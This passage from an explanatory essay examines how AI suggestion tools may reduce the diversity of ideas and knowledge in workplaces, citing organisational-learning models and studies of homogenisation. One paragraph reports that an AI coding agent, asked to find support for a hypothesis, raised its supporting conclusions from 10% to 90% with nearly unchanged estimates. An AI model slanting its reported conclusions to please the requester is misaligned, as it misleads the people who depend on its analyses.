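If members learn from the code quickly, their average knowledge also rises quickly. But they soon all believe the same things, and learning stops because nobody has a different belief that could correct the code. If members learn slowly, some keep unusual beliefs long enough for the correct ones to enter the code, and the organisation ends up with more knowledge.

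A mixture of fast and slow learners does well, though slow learners contribute most of the new knowledge and fast learners gain most from it. Moderate staff turnover also raises the organisation's knowledge when members learn quickly, because newcomers bring in beliefs that the code lacks. When members learn slowly, turnover lowers that knowledge, because people leave before they have learned much.

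A suggestion tool resembles March's code if it learns from the best workers and everyone else learns from it. Adherence then corresponds to how fast members learn from the code. The comparison suggests that a company can raise adherence too far even when the suggestions are good, because it loses the disagreements that would have improved the tool's next version.

Real workers have an advantage over March's members, who never test their beliefs against reality. If Joel sends a customer a wrong suggestion, the customer may tell him, and he can try something else. So a desk where everyone follows the tool can still produce new knowledge, though less where feedback is poor.

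The code is also valuable. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which builds on March's work, emphasises that a well-organised group can learn things its members could not learn alone. Without some shared record, Marta's best solutions would help only her own customers.

### When variety has value

When a customer can't log in because caps lock is on, there is one right answer, and nobody benefits if Marta and Joel give different ones. Variety helps here only in finding or checking that answer. For a new product, a research method or an advertising campaign, there may be several good answers, and a firm can collect many proposals and keep the best.

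Suppose a firm wants one new product and asks ten employees to propose one each. The quality of their ideas averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. If the ideas are independent and quality follows a bell curve, the best of the ten will average about 65. Now suppose a shared tool raises the average to 53 but makes the ideas so similar that half of the variation in quality is common to all ten. The best idea then averages about 64, so the firm ends up with a slightly worse product idea even though the typical employee's idea has improved.

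With less overlap, the best idea is better with the tool than without it. If the ideas share only a tenth of their variation, the best one averages about 68. The break-even point in this example is about 35% shared variation, so whether a loss of variety matters depends on its size and on how much the tool improves the average idea. A support desk uses every reply it writes, so it should mostly care about the average.

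### Have writing and ideas become more alike?

*Does generative AI make us think alike?*, a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), is the best summary of the evidence on ideas. It combined 61 results from 19 studies of people who did creative work with AI. AI had a small but statistically significant effect, making different people's output more similar in meaning. The effect was stronger when the task restricted the topic than when people could write almost anything. Most tasks at work restrict the topic, so the average may understate the effect in the workplace.

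According to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, the effect also appeared in studies outside the laboratory. De Rooij and Biskjaer liken it to fixation, in which seeing an example limits what people think of next. They also found signs that ideas may stay more alike after people stop using the AI. If so, occasionally working without it would do less to restore variety.

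The measured changes in writing style are larger. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three language models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026, they report that the variance in writing complexity from text to text fell by 21–50%, or about 11–29% in standard deviation.

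The variance fell significantly in ten of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and type of text in the main results. One of those falls, of about 18%, is outside the reported range. The changes in the other two combinations could have been due to chance. One was a fall, and the other was a rise when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of research abstracts.

Outside the experiment, Sourati and colleagues found that the complexity of writing in Reddit stories, research abstracts and local news became less varied after ChatGPT's release. In the abstracts, the decline had begun before the release. In the news articles, the amount of AI-written text did not predict the change, so something else may have caused it.

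The rewritten texts kept nearly all of their original meaning, so they converged in style but not in content. A company may want this similarity, since customers seldom benefit from varied wording in refund policies. The lost variety matters more when a reader needs to learn something about the writer. Software that guessed writers' traits, such as their age group or personality, was less accurate after the rewriting.

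Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that support workers' chats became more similar, which could reflect both style and content. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani, 2026) describes a product development experiment at Procter & Gamble that bears more directly on content. Without AI, research staff tended to make technical proposals and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI both groups' proposals were more balanced.

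This convergence between departments may well have improved the proposals, because a product has to work and also sell. It doesn't show that the company ended up with fewer distinct ideas, because two proposals with the same mix of technical and commercial content can describe nearly identical products or entirely different ones.

### AI that chose more varied methods than people

Research methods are a good test of variety because there are often many defensible ways to analyse the same data. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, to analyse whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 research teams had already studied. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times, with no memory of its earlier attempts.

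Codex and Claude Code both used a range of methods. Codex ran about 18 statistical models per attempt, similar to the 16 per team in a random sample of 20 human teams, and its methods were similarly varied. Claude Code ran about 53 models per attempt and used a wider range of methods. Both produced estimates broadly similar to the researchers', and most of the human and AI results were compatible with no effect.

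This is good evidence that AI doesn't always narrow the range of approaches. One model can produce variety when a task leaves many choices open and the user runs it repeatedly. But the number of analyses is an imperfect measure of variety. Codex used the same basic type of regression in 95% of its attempts. Both AI agents also differed from the researchers in the same direction when they combined several survey questions into one scale, apparently because they chose a more uniform set of questions.

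The wording of the request had a much larger effect on the conclusions. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of its reports supporting it rose from 10% to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. A department that gives everyone the same instructions could therefore get varied analyses that all reach the same mistaken conclusion.

The experiment included no workers to accept or reject suggestions. An employee who asks for one analysis and takes the first result won't see the variety that 20 attempts would produce. But two colleagues who each do this might use different methods, which a tool with a fixed list of replies would not allow.

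### What the next tool learns from

The support tool that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied was trained partly on the chats of top performers. Suppose Marta is a top performer who finds a better way to fix a login fault. If her chat goes into the training data, the next version of the tool can suggest her fix to Joel. But if she accepts an existing suggestion that is good enough, she may never find the better fix, and no later version can learn it from her. Her chat still goes into the data as a top performer's work, even though the tool wrote the reply.

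Some features of the tool limit this problem. Its training data included whether each problem was solved, so a popular suggestion that often failed would not look like a success. The tool also gave no suggestion when it had too little data, so workers still had to find their own answers to many unfamiliar problems, where new solutions are most useful.

There is little evidence that this loop harms real tools. In customer support, the best workers followed suggestions about as often as everyone else, and more often as time passed, which is the first step in the loop. But none of the workplace studies followed a tool through several rounds of retraining to see whether its suggestions became worse or less varied.

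Most of what economists say about the later steps comes from mathematical models. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, start from the idea that a worker's effort can benefit others as well as solve the problem at hand. A worker who investigates one customer's payroll fault fixes it and also learns something about payroll software that could help everyone. The worker has little reason to consider that wider benefit. If AI supplies the answer, the worker makes less effort, and shared knowledge grows more slowly.

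In the model, people need both shared knowledge and advice about their own case. Better AI advice improves their decisions at first, but it can reduce shared knowledge until they are worse off. If the advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply enough in response, shared knowledge eventually disappears, which the paper calls "knowledge collapse". Better ways of pooling what people learn always help. A summary by the MIT Stone Center also describes the more drastic remedy of temporarily banning AI that gives personalised advice, then permanently limiting its accuracy.

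*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the result depends on how strongly people reduce their effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure. It also disputes their assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge, and considers deliberately inaccurate AI mostly unworkable. These are strong objections to the prediction of collapse. In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues do let AI produce some knowledge, and shared knowledge then shrinks but does not vanish.

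Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that the model has no overlapping generations in which experienced people pass on what they know. In a workplace, Marta could teach Joel directly, but that protection lasts only while she stays and keeps her skill, as the Finnish accounting firm discovered when its expert left.

Researchers have observed a decline in public contributions. Studies cited by Acemoglu and colleagues found that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell as people turned to AI, and that people read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects ChatGPT handles well. Fewer posts do not necessarily mean less new knowledge, because many of the missing questions may already have had answers. The harm would come from losing the rare posts that solved something new, and researchers can't tell from a count of posts how many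 of those have been lost.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to examine how the speed of retraining affects what people learn. In the model, people repeatedly adjust their beliefs towards those of the people they listen to, while an AI system learns from everyone's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the system updates too quickly, it mostly learns from opinions it has just influenced, and a large group whose members listen mainly to one another can gain too much weight. No way of weighting the training data then reliably improves learning across different kinds of social network, though some weightings do when updates are slower.

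### Keeping some judgments independent

In the same model, several specialised systems work better than a single general one, because a mistake in one subject is then less likely to spread to other subjects. A company could, for example, keep separate tools for payroll and account access, each trained on the relevant team's cases. A payroll mistake could still reach the whole payroll team.

To limit that, the company could give members of the same team different tools. Suppose two tools are each wrong on 15% of cases and the correlation between their errors is 0.4, similar to the figure for different models in the forecasting experiment. Both are then wrong on about 7% of cases, according to the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use. The whole team would therefore get a wrong suggestion about half as often as with one tool, even though the tools share many mistakes.

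Each worker still sees as many wrong suggestions as before. The benefit comes when a customer calls back or a colleague reviews the case, because the next worker may have the tool that is right. If the second tool is clearly less accurate, its users will make more mistakes, which could easily outweigh this benefit.

An independent first judgment can give a similar benefit without a second tool. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a committee that has to hire two people. Under the conditions of their theorem, the committee should hire the top person on its list, then meet again and make a new ranking before choosing the second. A support desk could pass an unsolved case to someone who answers before seeing either the suggestion or the first worker's reply. Only unsolved cases would need this, so the extra time might be acceptable.

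When the task is to come up with ideas, employees could write down their own proposals before they consult the AI. The firm would then have the independent proposals as well as the improved ones. It could also run the AI several times and look at all the results, as Alizadeh and colleagues did.

To protect future training data, the company could record which replies workers wrote themselves and give those more weight. It could also switch off the tool for some tickets. Switching it off for 5,000 tickets would cause about 550 extra mistakes if every worker were like Joel, but would prevent about 150 if they were all like Marta, who is more accurate without suggestions.

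Independent answers are therefore easiest to get from the best workers, whose answers are probably also the most useful. Since the tool did so little for the top support workers, a company would lose very little by letting them work without it for part of the week, and the next version of the tool would be trained on more original solutions.
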